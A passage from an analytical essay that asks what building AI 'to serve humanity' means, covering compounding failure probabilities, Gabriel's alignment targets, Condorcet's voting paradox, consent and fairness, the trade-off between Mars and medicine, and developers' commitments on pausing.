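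OpenAI recognises part of the problem in a recent statement of its aims, which says that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". Yet its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and such systems would make human workers dispensable. A pause on superintelligence would not solve this, because companies could go on replacing people with the AI they already have. It would give governments more time to change taxes and ownership, though they might not use it.

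### How the conditions combine

Building AI to serve humanity leads to a good outcome only if the AI pursues the intended goal, its developer sticks to that purpose, nobody else can use it for mass harm, and its helpful uses don't add up to a loss of human control. If each of these four conditions had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

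The four conditions probably aren't independent, because a company in a hurry may neglect both alignment and security. The chance that everything went well would be 90% if the failures always occurred together and 60% if they never did. People might also notice many failures in time and correct them, so the 34% chance of some failure is not a 34% chance of extinction. But confidence about each part doesn't justify the same confidence about the whole. For a 99% chance of success with four independent conditions, each would need to be about 99.75% likely.

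The same arithmetic can support either speed or delay. If a delay raises the chance that the AI has the intended goal from 90% to 95% and changes nothing else, the overall chance of success rises from 66% to 69%. But if the delay also lets a developer with only an 80% chance of keeping to the purpose take the lead, the overall chance falls to 62%. Both developers may have promised to serve humanity, so no one could tell from the promise alone which situation they were in.

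### Who decides what serves humanity?

Suppose a government tells an AI to put a million people on Mars by 2060. If the AI follows the instruction literally, it could deliver a million people who die within a month. If it follows the government's intention, it will try to build a city where they can live. If it follows people's preferences, it will send only those who want to go, and if it follows their interests, it might advise most of them to stay at home. None of this settles whether it is right to raise children there, which depends on moral values. Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes these possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that developers have to choose among them or combine them, and he doesn't think better engineering can settle the choice.

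Gabriel also thinks it is a mistake to search for the one true morality and build it into AI, because people would still disagree about whether the developers had found it. He would look instead for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. These might come from ideas with wide international support, such as human rights, from asking what rules people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, or from combining everyone's views by voting.

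Voting doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank medicine, Mars and safety research as the first use of AI:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Medicine | Mars | Safety research |
| Settlers | Mars | Safety research | Medicine |
| Worriers | Safety research | Medicine | Mars |

Two of the three groups prefer medicine to Mars, two prefer Mars to safety research, and two prefer safety research to medicine. Whatever the world chose, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Real opinions may not split so neatly, but anyone who claims to know what humanity wants has to explain how they combined people's preferences.

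It also matters who has a vote. Altman wants people to make key decisions about AI "via democratic processes" rather than leave them to AI laboratories alone. If he means American democracy, about 96% of humanity would have no say. Future people can't vote, though Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its legal purpose from the "improvement of humanity" to humanity's "long term benefit", which seems to give future people more weight.

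Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, she shares the risk, so in fairness she should also share the benefits. This standard is demanding. Suppose she can expect to live another 70 years, and superintelligence carries a 5% risk of extinction. If it went well, it would have to add about 3.7 years to her life to make up for that risk. Her share would also be no use to her if it went badly, and nobody has asked her whether she accepts the bargain.

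Asking everyone for their consent might not be enough. Bostrom and colleagues warn that an AI could become persuasive enough to get almost anybody to agree to almost anything. A majority in favour of a faster launch would then prove little if people had learned about the subject from the AI its owners wanted to launch. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might need their own AI adviser before their consent counted.

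For now, the people who run AI companies make most of these decisions. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Musk would control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval. Anthropic's trust gives some power to people without a financial stake in the company. Anthropic has also invited outsiders to examine its constitution, but Lawfare asks whether those outsiders will have any real authority to change it. Suleyman asks of companies that claim to be building AI for humanity, "who gets to judge?" He calls for oversight and coordination but doesn't say who should judge.

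### Mars or medicine?

Settling Mars and curing disease could both be described as serving humanity, but they compete for many of the same resources, including money, engineers and computing power. SpaceX reportedly hoped to raise about $75 billion in its share sale (Fortune, 2026). That is roughly one and a half times the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of America's medical research. Much of SpaceX's spending goes on AI, however, so the figure isn't the cost of settling Mars.

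Building AI "to serve humanity" doesn't settle whether to count only people alive today or to count future people equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same computing power could either bring a treatment forward and save 500,000 patients, or make a Martian city self-sufficient one year sooner. In that year, the city would protect humanity from a 0.02% chance of a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. For people alive today, the treatment is clearly better, because the city would save hardly any of them. If future people count equally, and humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, the city saves an expected 0.0002 × 80 trillion future lives, or 16 billion.

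The two programmes would also require different things from AI developers, since specialised AI might be enough for medicine but robots on Mars would need more autonomy. Supporters of either programme could therefore see the other as putting humanity second.

Bostrom and colleagues offer some hope that the conflict would fade after a safe superintelligence arrived. If the economy became vastly larger, tiny shares of it could pay for both excellent medicine and colonising Mars. It would then matter more for those in charge to care a little about many goals than to care a lot about one.

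This works best for goals that people oppose only because of the cost. Medicine is mostly like that, but settling space isn't, because people such as Deudney and Torres think large settlements would be dangerous even if they were free. More wealth would just make those settlements easier to build. Expecting plenty later also doesn't help anyone decide what to do first, or how much risk to take to get there.

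### A purpose that says something about pace

OpenAI's charter did connect the purpose of serving humanity to the speed of development, by promising to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. This is a sensible promise for a company that cared more about humanity than about winning. But only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was careful enough, and it could always conclude that none was.

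Altman's 2026 principles repeat the mission without this promise, but he expects periods when AI developers and governments must make sure they have solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He doesn't say how they would know the problems were solved, or who could stop a company that disagreed. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give anyone that power.

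A commitment to serve humanity settles the aim of building AI. It rules out building superintelligence so that one company or country can dominate the others, and it gives everyone exposed to the danger a claim to the benefits. But two developers who sincerely shared this aim could disagree about whether to launch a system with a 5% risk of killing everyone, what evidence would show that the risk was 5%, and whether the decision was theirs to make. A developer who wanted people to rely on the commitment would have to state the highest risk it would accept, let independent experts measure the system's risk, and give someone else the power to block the launch.
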